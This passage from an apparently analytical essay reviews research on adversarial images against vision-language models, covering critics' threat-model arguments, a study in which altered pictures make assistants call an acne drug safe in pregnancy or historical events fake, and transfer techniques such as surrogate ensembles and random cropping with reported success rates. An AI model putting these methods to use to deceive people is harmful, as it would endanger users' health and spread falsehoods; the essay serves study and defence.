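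Small shifts do affect models. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a fixed one-pixel change fooled the networks of the time in 30% of cases, without any search for a harmful one. *Lost in Translation* (2024) found that the problem persisted in later models, with a one-pixel shift significantly changing the representation of about 40% of test images in leading models, including an open version of CLIP. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a changed representation doesn't always mean a wrong answer. But both concern invisible changes, and a defence could score well on the standard test without addressing them.

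The random starting picture is also unrealistic for most attackers. The spammer, the phone thief and the people in disguise all choose what to present. An attacker with that freedom may not need a perturbation, because every model misclassifies some ordinary pictures. The attacker can submit unaltered pictures until one gets through, which Gilmer and colleagues called the "test set attack". If a filter misclassifies 5% of the relevant pictures, this takes 20 attempts on average. A defence that raises the filter's error rate on ordinary pictures to 10% cuts the average to 10, and many of the defences in the survey did raise that error rate. As an example of the attack, the paper reproduces the kind of pictures that people had posted after fooling a phone app that detects hot dogs, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

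Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a defence that succeeds under the standard rules succeeds under others. They took the leading defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. They then changed the background without limit, leaving each digit and its immediate surroundings untouched. The digits stayed legible, but the defence had no robustness against this attack. They had similar success drawing a line across the picture at a random angle, which required no access to the model's weights and took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake.

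Goodfellow didn't agree with all of this, and the paper includes a separate statement of his view. The other authors tended to treat a model with more errors as easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against several models. The pictures that the fast gradient sign method produces are a vanishingly small share of all possible pictures, but most undefended models get them wrong. Some loss of ordinary accuracy may therefore be worth accepting, depending on how often attackers turn up. If a defence adds a percentage points of error on ordinary pictures and removes b points on attacked ones, it reduces total error when attacked pictures make up more than

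a / (a + b)

of the input. With a = 4 and b = 46, that is 8%. In a real comparison that the paper reprints, the threshold for one defence was 7.1%, assuming that attackers used exactly the method in the test.

Goodfellow's criteria have held up better than a simple count of errors. An attacker who can't inspect a commercial assistant depends on errors the assistant shares with public models. The test set attack does little for an attacker who needs a particular photograph to cause a specific mistake.

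### Research problems and threat models

In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), Catherine Olsson, who had worked on adversarial examples at Google, separated two reasons for caring about them. An unsolved research problem is something nobody yet knows how to do, such as building a classifier that no faint perturbation can fool. A threat model describes who might attack a real system, what they want and what they can do. Olsson thought that machine learning experts usually understood the difference but that journalists and policymakers often missed it.

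The panda that a network labels a gibbon is evidence of an unsolved problem, but it isn't evidence of a threat until someone can name a person who gains from the mistake. Researchers could therefore accept the criticism and carry on. They can reasonably simplify a hard problem to make progress on it, for instance by setting a fixed limit on changes to the image and giving the attacker full access to the model. Gilmer and colleagues recount that Goodfellow and the others who introduced the ε test meant it as a toy problem of this kind and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. The same simplifications are misleading in a security assessment, where the outcome depends on the attacker's real options.

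Florian Tramèr, another researcher known for work on attacks, reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 talk, *Does Adversarial Machine Learning Research Matter?* Tramèr wrote in the abstract that attacks on machine learning models "do not seem to occur in the wild" despite all the research on them, and explained that the attackers in academic papers are either too strong or too weak to be realistic. The attacker in the standard ε test can be both. The test often gives the attacker the model's weights, which the operator of a commercial service keeps secret, but forbids visible changes, which a real attacker could often make. Gilmer and colleagues had noted that an attacker might get only one attempt on a social media site, since the site could ban someone for the first pornographic upload.

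The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an invisible attack leaves little to report and the victim may blame the error on an unreliable model. Still, criminals do attack spam filters and copyright detectors, and people have documented those attacks in detail, so the absence of any comparable case after eight years was some evidence that adversarial images were not a threat.

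In the same year, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, turned the complaint into a checklist in the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*. Carlini, who had broken many published defences, asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" and judged attacks by whether they had new ideas, a real system as the target and a realistic threat model. The early examples all had new ideas, but each failed at least one of the other two criteria. Only attacks on ad blockers met all three.

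Carlini used the list to direct research as well as to criticise it, and proposed content filters and malware detectors as targets in the slides. Carlini noted there that someone attacking a content filter can send only a limited number of queries and knows neither the network's design nor how the service preprocesses images, and that limits on the size of a perturbation "don't matter" for malware, because a malicious program only has to keep working. A year later, in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) still asked "Who even is the adversary here?" and called for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

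### What the sceptics accepted

None of these critics thought vision models were robust. They objected to the standard test partly because it made the defender's job too easy. Two months after the Gilmer paper, Brown, Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Olsson, proposed a contest with far looser rules for attackers in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). Defenders would submit a model that tells birds from bicycles. Attackers could inspect it completely and send it any picture, as long as every human judge agreed which of the two the picture showed. The model could decline to answer when unsure, but a single confident mistake would mean defeat. The first model to last 90 days would win half the prize money.

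The task is trivial for people, and the team chose it because ordinary models could also do it perfectly on normal test pictures. They proposed the contest because every known system made "confident and blatant errors" when someone set out to cause them. In Gilmer's earlier work on an artificial dataset, an attacker could also reliably find errors in a model that was wrong less than once in 100 million random cases.

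The critics also saw good reasons, unrelated to crime, to study small perturbations. Carlini's later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes a model that labels a cat as guacamole. "This is not a real threat," Carlini told the audience, since nobody needs to turn cats into guacamole, but the error points to something fundamental about how these models behave. Attacks are also a useful test of reliability, because a model that someone can't make fail on purpose is unlikely to fail by chance.

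*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a scientific reason to study these attacks. A classifier that outperforms people on ordinary pictures can do no better than random guessing on perturbed ones, far worse than even an uninformed person. Robustness therefore measures progress that accuracy doesn't capture. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, describes progress on robustness as slow even for small perturbations, which it counts among the "toy" problems.

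Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who claim a security benefit to describe a realistic attacker, preferably one who already exists. They asked everyone else to present their work as a contribution to machine learning. They did not ask anyone to stop the research. In a footnote, Goodfellow added that basic research on small perturbations might later have implications for security.

### When the view would have to change

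The view rests on a failed search for examples, so a good example would count against it. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that "realistic scenarios may emerge in which the standard rules apply". Their objections to the stop sign, the licence plate and the cheque imply what such a scenario would need. The attacker must need a particular picture to be misread and be unable to substitute another. Someone who would object to a visible change must see the picture but be unable to correct the model's mistake. The attacker must have no easier way to get the same result. The attack must also cause harm despite any safeguards outside the model, which developers can often add. A voice assistant, for example, can notify its owner whenever it receives a command.

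Within months, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) presented the first serious candidate in *AdVersarial*, a study of ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. They replied directly to Gilmer and colleagues in a footnote. An advertising network has to get a specific advertisement past the blocker without the reader noticing anything odd, and it can't keep trying new ones until one gets through. Because the blocker runs on the reader's own computer, the network can download it and inspect its weights. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the usual rules, including invisible changes, were "entirely appropriate" here. They fooled all seven visual detectors they tested, including two they built to imitate a system that the company behind Adblock Plus was developing. They also showed how one Facebook user could post an altered picture that made such a blocker hide another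 user's post.

This case also complicates the argument that attackers have easier methods. Websites were already evading ad blockers by scrambling their pages' code, which takes no machine learning. That trick stops working once a blocker analyzes the page as it appears on screen, which gives the advertiser a reason to attack the blocker's vision model. When defenders close off an easier method, an adversarial image may be the best option left.

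Ad blocking is a narrow exception, though. The harm is that people see advertisements they had tried to avoid, and an advertiser could probably tolerate a faintly visible pattern. The exception refutes the claim that no realistic case exists, but not the broader judgement that the danger was small. Gilmer and colleagues had also already proposed that researchers facing such an exception study that system and test defences on it, without assuming that the results apply elsewhere.

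A larger change would come from systems whose users rely on the model to tell them what a picture means. The bank teller and the traffic-camera reviewer could correct the machine because they knew what they were looking at, but someone who asks an assistant whether a mushroom is safe to eat may not know. In the death cap study, Zhang and colleagues argue that for such assistants imperceptibility is "the property that enables harm". Tramèr, one of the sceptics of 2021, is a co-author.

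## The case that widely used AI assistants have made them a practical threat

Zhang and colleagues concede that critics had "reasonably asked: so what?" about images altered to make a model mistake a panda for a gibbon. They cite Tramèr's own talk, *Does Adversarial Machine Learning Research Matter?*, as an example of that criticism. They argue that the answer has changed because people now ask models what a picture shows and act on the reply.

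The team calls the attack "AI authority laundering". The attacker wants to spread a false claim that few people would believe from a stranger, so they make a picture that causes a trusted assistant to state that claim as an honest answer.

### How far people rely on the answers

The argument depends on people asking assistants such questions and believing the replies. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests on X to Grok or Perplexity, another AI tool, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Seeing the bots' fact-checks changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. The count covers fact-checks of every kind, so it is better evidence of trust in general than of trust in what a model sees.

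Assistants also misjudge pictures that were not designed to fool them. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly said an altered photograph from a White House dinner was authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several chatbots when it asked them about fake content circulating online.

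Errors like these could weaken the case for a new threat. People who notice them may trust assistants less, and would then be harder to mislead through an assistant's answers. Zhang and colleagues reply that ordinary errors have become much rarer, so the models' credibility is growing. An attacker could also wait for an ordinary error, but it would rarely be the right one, since the death cap poster, for example, needs Grok to make a particular mistake about a particular photograph.

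### The model, the adversary and the observer

The study's threat model has three parties. In the mushroom case, the model is Grok, the adversary is whoever posts the photograph, and the observer is the person who reads the post and Grok's reply. An attack succeeds if the model's response advances the adversary's aim and the observer cannot tell the exchange from a reference the adversary has chosen, usually a normal conversation about a normal picture. A scrawl across the mushroom might cause Grok to make a mistake, but it would also make the reader suspicious. An invisible change fails if Grok still gives its warning.

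The observer differs from case to case. For a dishonest seller, it is an auditor who may inspect the product picture months later, so the picture must look like a routine upload. The study also distinguishes an assistant's authority with people, who believe what it asserts, from its authority with platforms, which treat its willingness to process content as a sign that the content is acceptable. In most of the team's attempts, altered pictures also got past content filters and image generators' safety checks.

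The team plans an attack by first imagining an adversary with complete control over images, which they call the perception oracle. They look for a picture to which the desired falsehood would be an honest response, then compute pixel changes that move the attack image's embedding towards that picture's embedding.

The oracle also shows the limit of such attacks. In the earlier example of the rumour about Elon Musk's death, even the oracle fails unless it also writes the question, because Grok can search the news and will find no report of it.

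Access to the news protects a model against false claims about events, but it doesn't help much when the picture is the only evidence, as with an unfamiliar mushroom or pill. Searching for the picture may not help either. When the team altered a photograph of Donald Trump so that vision models would identify him as Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk, even from a screenshot of the altered picture.

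### Whether this answers the sceptics

Gilmer and colleagues had looked for a realistic attacker who needs a change that people can't notice. The person behind the death cap post comes close. They can't use a photograph of a real oyster mushroom, because the forager would then learn to recognise the edible species. A label or a strange pattern might mislead Grok, but it would also give the forager a reason to doubt the post. The forager also can't correct Grok's mistake.

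The forager never sees the original photograph, so the poster's altered version only has to look like an ordinary picture of a mushroom. It doesn't have to be indistinguishable from the original and can contain a little visible noise. In the sceptics' scheme, the poster is closer to the banned visitor in a convincing disguise than to the attacker in the defence papers. The sceptics' complaint about the ε test still holds, because a defence that stops only the faintest changes wouldn't protect the forager.

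The attacker in this study is also more realistic than those Tramèr criticised in 2021, knowing nothing about the assistant's weights, design or hidden instructions and computing every picture on public CLIP models. This attacker can also rehearse by sending versions of the picture to the assistant from a private account until one works, and only then posting it. Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out that a social media site may ban someone after a single bad upload, but a rehearsal avoids most of that risk. If each version works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n versions works is

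1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 22%, the lowest targeted rate in the study's celebrity test, the chance that at least one of five versions works is about 71%. Versions of the same attack tend to fail together, so the real gain is probably smaller. Still, the team is right that a single-attempt success rate understates what a patient attacker can do. They also deliberately used only basic techniques so that their results would be a lower bound.

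The study documents no real victims. The team carried out all of the attacks itself, and the study discusses what platforms should do "if" such attacks start to appear. Its claim that the threat is practical therefore means that someone could carry out these attacks on real services today.

### Medicine, food and shopping

In one test, the team used a picture of a package of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause major birth defects. They altered it so that AI models would mistake the package for Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women, and asked whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. ChatGPT, in its thinking mode, replied that it generally was. Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Grok 4.2, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also called it safe, each in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and gave a warning.

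These answers all concern one altered picture, so they show that the mistake recurs when the question is repeated, but not how often an attacker could produce such a picture for another medicine. The attacker also has to supply the picture. Someone who photographs their own medicine box sends the assistant a clean image, so the danger is limited to pictures from other people, such as those in posts and shop listings.

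The team also did the reverse, altering a picture of Tylenol, a painkiller that doctors consider safe in pregnancy, so that Grok 4.2 would mistake it for Roaccutane. Grok then warned of severe harm to the baby. It was describing the known risks of a different medicine, so the paper's claim that Grok amplified the conspiracy theory that Tylenol causes autism is a stretch. A believer might well take the warning as confirmation, though. In a simpler case, like the death cap post, Grok mistook a pufferfish, which contains a toxin that can kill within hours, for an edible rockfish and supplied a recipe.

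The attacker's motive is easier to see in the shopping cases. When the team asked the models to choose between pictures of a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, every model recommended the Casio. After the team altered the picture of the $50 watch to make the models identify it as a $10,000 Rolex, every model recommended the $50 watch. A seller could profit from this by altering only the pictures in its own listings, without tampering with anyone else's files.

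A second test used ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in assistant. The team took a screenshot of Amazon's top results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's picture with one of a watch made of candy, altered to make AI models identify it as an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than the others. The test used one edited screenshot and Atlas only gave advice, so the result doesn't establish that an agent would buy the wrong product.

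An attacker can also target a competitor's product. All six models preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung, but most switched after the team altered the Apple picture to look more like a toy candy watch to a model. A perturbation budget of 4/255 was enough. This result is harder to interpret than the Rolex one because noise of any kind might make a product look worse, but it is unlikely to make a $50 watch look like a luxury item.

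### Historical photographs and famous faces

Two of the tests on what models assert used enough pictures to give meaningful rates. One was the celebrity test, with 90 altered pictures. In the other, the team altered eight photographs of well-documented events towards the phrase "fake news", including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks, the arrival of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The team asked each model about each picture five times, for 40 answers per model, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer called the event fake.

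| Model | Calls the historical event fake | Names the intended celebrity | Fails to name the real celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
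| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

According to the paper, the manipulated historical photographs usually fooled every model except Claude, but they fooled Qwen in only 19 of its 40 answers. Every model called the event fake at least once for seven of the eight pictures.

Another possible explanation for the "fake" verdicts is that the models simply detected the noise left by the pixel changes. ChatGPT's answer that the moon landing image "appears altered / synthetic" was true of the file it had received. To rule this out, the team would have needed to compare the altered photographs with unaltered copies and with copies containing unrelated noise of the same size, but the paper reports neither comparison.

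In a test described in its appendix, the team showed models a portrait of a woman next to a copy altered to make them see a man. Claude Opus 4.6 described two different people of different genders, and Grok and ChatGPT also failed to match the two pictures. But when the team asked which picture had been manipulated, all the models chose correctly and pointed to the visible noise. A model can therefore detect the tampering and still be misled by the altered picture.

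Other studies suggest that noise affects such verdicts, but how much remains unclear. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) asked a small open model to rate on a ten-point scale how real a picture looked. They added faint, fine-grained noise, choosing at each step whichever of 20 random patterns lowered the rating most. For photographs from one standard collection, the average rating fell from 9.2 to 8.5, but the share that the model classed as real fell only from 91.6% to 91.0%.

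*From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) found a larger effect with a single picture. Its perturbation imitated atmospheric effects and was meant to mislead a system that retrieves satellite images, yet 19 of 37 models judged the picture synthetic or manipulated. That share is within the range Zhang and colleagues report for historical photographs, though the question and the kind of picture differed. Noise might explain much of the result on Claude and Qwen, and perhaps less of the near-perfect rates on Grok and Gemini.

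As a control, the team could alter the same eight photographs towards something irrelevant, such as a bowl of fruit, with the same limit on how much each image changes, and ask the same question. If the models still answered "fake", the target phrase would have made no difference. That verdict might be just as useful to a conspiracy theorist, but it would be evidence that assistants misinterpret signs of editing. This is a different weakness from perceiving the wrong content, and cruder editing might exploit it equally well.

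The attack also affects only the altered copy of an image. Someone who asks about a clean copy of the moon landing photograph gets the usual answer, so a conspiracy theorist has to get people to ask about the altered one.

The celebrity test is stronger evidence because unrelated noise would be unlikely to make Grok name the one person out of nine whom the attacker chose. Attacks worked better between people of the same gender, and attempts to pass a man off as a female celebrity succeeded only 23% of the time. The success rate was 62% between white celebrities and also between South Asian celebrities, but at most 29% in any pairing that involved Black celebrities. Each group has only two or three members, and pose or lighting may explain part of the difference.

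The column for failing to name the real person deserves less weight here, because a smear needs a specific wrong name.

The team tried such a smear with a screenshot of a news article about an arrest for drug dealing, altered so that models would see a portrait of Musk. Grok and Qwen named Musk in all five attempts. GPT and Claude declined to identify anyone, while Gemini and Llama named neither Musk nor the real subject. A second screenshot reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, whose name was in the text. Every model except Llama named Musk in every attempt. GPT's and Claude's earlier refusals evidently depended on the kind of article rather than on a firm rule against naming people.

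### What makes the attack fail

Text in the picture is the most reliable obstacle to these attacks. When the team altered only the photograph in a news screenshot and left the article's words alone, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked, but the attack failed again when they asked "what does this article say about the person?" because the model used the headline to find the full article and the right name. The medicine packages also needed the larger perturbation budget of 32/255 because of their large print.

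A long answer can also expose the attack. When the team asked an open question about the altered Tylenol image, Grok gave the wrong verdict and then explained the dangers of Roaccutane, which would alert anyone who knew they were holding Tylenol. When the team also asked for a one-sentence answer, Grok gave the same verdict without the explanation. In another test, Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes over new ones and mentioned the worn pair's "Air Jordan styling", which the shoes didn't have.

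Some of the study's most striking answers came from questions that asked for brevity, which real users may not do. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), which examines threads on X where someone has tagged Grok, the question is almost always just "is this true?" An attacker can easily predict this question and plan for it, but it leaves Grok room to explain its answer. On X, the attacker can instead ask Grok publicly for a short answer, which other people then read.

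Success depends heavily on the size of the budget. In the celebrity test, targeted success was close to zero on all the models at 4/255 and well above the main results at 16/255. An attacker with access to the weights needs a smaller budget, as the white-box results on Qwen3-VL at 4/255 showed. The Apple Watch attack also worked at 4/255, probably because it only had to make a product look less desirable, while the celebrity attack had to produce one particular face. Running more rounds helped until about 10,000, after which results changed little for most models and Gemini became slightly harder to mislead.

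Zhang and colleagues admit that their changes aren't fully invisible, even at 4/255 or 8/255, especially in large pictures. An experiment in which they optimised random pixels to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking" suggests why. The resulting image contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words "Elon" and "smoke". The perturbation seems to add a faint version of the target to the picture, which would help it work on models the attacker has never seen but also gives an attentive person something to notice. They answer that an attacker doesn't have to fool everyone, since a seller profits even if only some customers miss the noise.

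The choice of examples is harder to defend. The team says its examples are "not cherry-picked", and the larger tests do include failures. But the team selected the source and target images by hand, and it acknowledges that an attack sometimes requires careful choice of both images and the question. The results therefore don't measure how likely the attack is to work on a random photograph of a medicine or a watch. This doesn't undermine the claim that such attacks are possible, since a real attacker would choose just as carefully.

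### Newer models and the companies' response

The companies have since replaced the models in the study. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of the successors in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (MLLM is another name for a VLM). In August 2026, they tried 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five recent commercial models. Each pair had an altered picture and the target picture it was meant to be mistaken for. The model's descriptions of the two matched in 56% to 61% of cases on three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% on Claude Opus 5 and 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

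Those figures come from a stronger attack and twice the usual budget, 16/255, so they don't show that newer models are easier to mislead. Under the same attack, the GPT-5.6 versions resisted somewhat better than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which were misled in 67% and 70% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 resisted better than Opus 4.8, which was misled in 82%. Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The results also support the claim that basic techniques give only a lower bound on how often attacks can succeed. Against GPT-5.4, the method of Jia and colleagues succeeded in 67% of cases and an older method in 22%, with the same budget and the same public models.

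Another AI model scored these descriptions and counted a similarity of 0.5 out of 1 as a success. That is a loose standard for an attacker who wants to poison someone and needs the attacked model to name a specific edible species, not just any mushroom. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that with a threshold of 0.9, success rates were only about 4% on GPT-5.4 and 12% on Claude Opus 4.6. Many harmful errors fall between these two thresholds, since a model can give dangerous advice without describing the target perfectly.

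The attacks also work outside the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But in these newer studies, models described pictures and weren't given the medicine, mushroom or shopping questions again, so it remains unclear how often a newer assistant's mistake would lead to harmful advice.

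Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to delay publication for two months. They say xAI never replied. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, lists the paper in its 2026 programme. There seems to be no detailed public critique of the paper, and no public statement from the companies whose models the researchers tested.

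## Whether the attacks work on models the attacker cannot inspect

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main commercial models secret, so we can't infer from white-box results on open models such as Qwen3-VL what would happen to someone using ChatGPT. An attacker targeting that person has to develop the picture on public models and rely on it transferring to ChatGPT. If such pictures rarely transferred, the sceptics would be right about the most widely used assistants, even if open models were vulnerable.

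According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share of adversarial images that carry over to another model ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. It is therefore more useful to ask which kinds of attack transfer, to which models, and by what standard of success than to look for a single rate.

### Why several surrogates work better than one

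Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five well-known image classifiers on 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. When they computed an untargeted attack on one classifier, each of the others misread between 61% and 95% of the altered pictures. Targeted attacks hardly transferred, and no other classifier gave the attacker's chosen label more than 4% of the time.

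They then computed each picture on four classifiers at once and tried it on the fifth. The attack maximised the average probability that the four gave to the target label t,

α₁J₁(t | x′) + α₂J₂(t | x′) + α₃J₃(t | x′) + α₄J₄(t | x′),

where Jᵢ is the probability from classifier i and the weights α were equal. Targeted success on the fifth classifier rose to between 11% and 46%, depending on which one they had left out. The changes were large, though. A typical pixel value moved by about 30 steps out of 255, while recent studies allow at most 8 or 16.

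The same paper offers a geometric explanation for the improvement. The gradients of different classifiers were almost at right angles, so the direction that most quickly fools one has very little effect on another. But the boundaries of the regions where the classifiers gave a particular label lined up well. In the plotted example, the four classifiers' regions for the target label had nearly the same centre, and the fifth classifier had a smaller region in the same place. An attack on one classifier can stop anywhere in its region, including parts that no other classifier shares. An attack on four has to stop where all their regions overlap, which is more likely to be inside the fifth classifier's region too.

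They also tried the pictures on Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, without knowing its design, training data or list of labels. They judged that Clarifai gave a label close to the target for 18% of the pictures computed using four classifiers and 2% of those computed using one.

Random transformations help for a similar reason. A perturbation can rely on exact pixel positions in a way that works only for one model and one way of preparing the picture. To prevent this, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, cropped the picture at random in every round, keeping at least half of it, and enlarged the crop to full size before comparing embeddings. The perturbation then has to work wherever the crop falls. When they matched whole pictures instead, they got the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on commercial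 models. This is overfitting, so an attacker can't judge a picture by how well it does on the surrogates.

Cropping can make successive steps of the attack change the image in nearly unrelated directions. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced this problem to the way encoders cut a picture into a fixed grid of squares. Moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every square. Two crops that shared 60% of their area gave gradients with a cosine similarity below 0.1.

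Their remedy is to average over several crops before each step. Suppose each crop's gradient is a shared part plus an accident of that crop, with variance σ². If the accidents have an average correlation of ρ, the variance left after averaging K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ².

With ten crops, a tenth of the variance is left if the accidents are uncorrelated, and 19% if ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0.1, no number of crops would bring the bound below 10%. Ten crops were enough to improve the attack noticeably. The team also aimed at several pictures similar to the target, which for the death cap would mean several photographs of oyster mushrooms rather than one.

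### Commercial models and the meaning of success

Li and colleagues ran the attack with three CLIP models as surrogates, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture and, separately, the target picture. A language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. On 100 pictures, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, 94% on o1, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

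A threshold of 0.3 is low, because the instructions to the scoring model describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "Related but not highly similar". If the target showed a child eating cake, a description of a table laid for a birthday party might pass. The paper also gives success rates at higher thresholds for a larger set of 1,000 pictures.

| Similarity threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
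|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Even at 0.3, the larger set gives a lower figure for GPT-4o than the 95% on the first 100 pictures.

The row that matters depends on the attacker, but 0.7 seems the fairest general threshold. Under the scoring instructions, only descriptions with the same subject and core meaning should score above 0.7. A threshold of 0.9 requires near-identical descriptions, which few attackers need. At 0.7, the attack still worked on GPT-4o two times in five, but almost never on Claude.

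The team's other measure leads to much the same conclusion. They wrote several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and counted how many of them, or near-synonyms, appeared in the model's description. GPT-4o's description matched at least one keyword for 82% of the pictures, at least half the keywords for 54%, and all of them for 13%. Some of the single matches are probably coincidence, because an older attack that almost never worked still matched one keyword about 8% of the time. That attack passed the 0.3 similarity threshold on GPT-4o only 2% of the time, so although the threshold is loose, pictures rarely pass it by chance.

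The attack also succeeded less often with a smaller budget. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 82% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255, still with the 0.3 threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was hard to mislead at any budget, and the attack's limited success on it depended on one surrogate. When the team dropped the CLIP model that cuts pictures into the largest squares, the rate on Claude fell from 26% to 3%, while the rate on GPT-4o only fell from 95% to 91%. A low rate may therefore only mean that the attacker picked the wrong surrogates. The team suggests that Claude relied more on the overall structure of a picture and GPT-4o more on fine detail.

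Step-by-step reasoning didn't protect o1 from the attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that such models reason only in text and share their vision components with the ordinary versions, so the reasoning starts after the model has misread the image.

Companies have since replaced all of these models. In the latest results, Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also reran the 2025 method, which reached 40%, 40% and 85% on the same models. They report keyword matches separately, so a stricter test would presumably give lower numbers here too.

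If the two sets of results are roughly comparable, OpenAI's models have become harder to mislead with the older method (from 95% to 40%) and Anthropic's much easier (from 37% to 85%). The exact sizes of these changes may not be reliable, since the pictures and settings may differ, but I see no clear general trend towards safety. The results are also consistent with other evidence from 2026, including the rates of 22% to 100% that Zhang and colleagues measured with a more basic attack.

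### Attacks that stay on the model they were made for

Other attempts at transfer have mostly failed. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open VLMs to study pictures optimised to make a model break its safety rules. The pictures always worked on the models they were made for and almost never on any other. They transferred no better to models that shared a vision encoder or language model with the one attacked. Optimising a picture on eight models together did not help either, which is surprising given how much ensembles help elsewhere.

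The exceptions were close relatives, such as two VLMs built from the same parts with slightly different training data. When answers were scored on how harmful and useful they were, the model a picture was made for scored about 87.5%. Its close relatives scored 40% to 60% with the picture and about 15% without it. Pictures made using eight close relatives together worked well on a ninth, but an outside attacker is unlikely to have eight close relatives of ChatGPT. Schaeffer and colleagues say that transferable attacks of this kind may exist, but that they failed to find them despite serious effort.

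Liu and Lao (2026) report a more recent negative result in *VisInject*. They tried to make four small open VLMs output planted phrases, such as "visit www.example.com", when a user asked an ordinary question about a picture. They combined seven phrases, seven pictures and 15 questions with several sets of models, at a budget of 16/255, and compared 6,615 answers with the answers to the unaltered pictures. By a simple text comparison, 66.4% of the answers had changed, but only two contained the phrase word for word and only 50 contained anything related to it.

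The average of 66.4% combines three models that changed their answers almost every time (98.6% to 100%) with a fourth, BLIP-2, that never did in 2,205 attempts. BLIP-2 shrinks the picture to half the width and height that the attack used, then compresses it into 32 vectors before the language model receives it. Either step could remove the perturbation. Liu and Lao also suspect a problem with their own method, but they didn't run the experiment that would distinguish these causes. A score of exactly zero is a little suspicious, since noise of this size should change an occasional word in two thousand answers. Someone should check that the altered pictures reached the model properly before anyone copies BLIP-2's design as a defence.

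*VisInject* is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks, because the four target models were also the surrogates. It mainly measures how much of a phrase survives the method. The attack first computes an abstract image that should produce the phrase, then passes that image through CLIP and a second network, which generates faint noise to add to an ordinary photograph. A CLIP embedding records a picture's subject far better than its exact wording, so the models' responses sometimes reflected the general topic but rarely included the phrase. For instance, an attack meant to make a model ask for a card number led one model to describe a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. Both word-for-word successes involved the web address. The paper describes one of them in detail, in which the model misidentified a screenshot of computer code as a web browser.

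They tested a commercial model only once, by manually uploading one picture to ChatGPT. GPT-4o detected the distortion, transcribed the code correctly and didn't mention the address. They kept no transcript, and one picture is weak evidence for or against the attack.

### Why some attacks transfer and others do not

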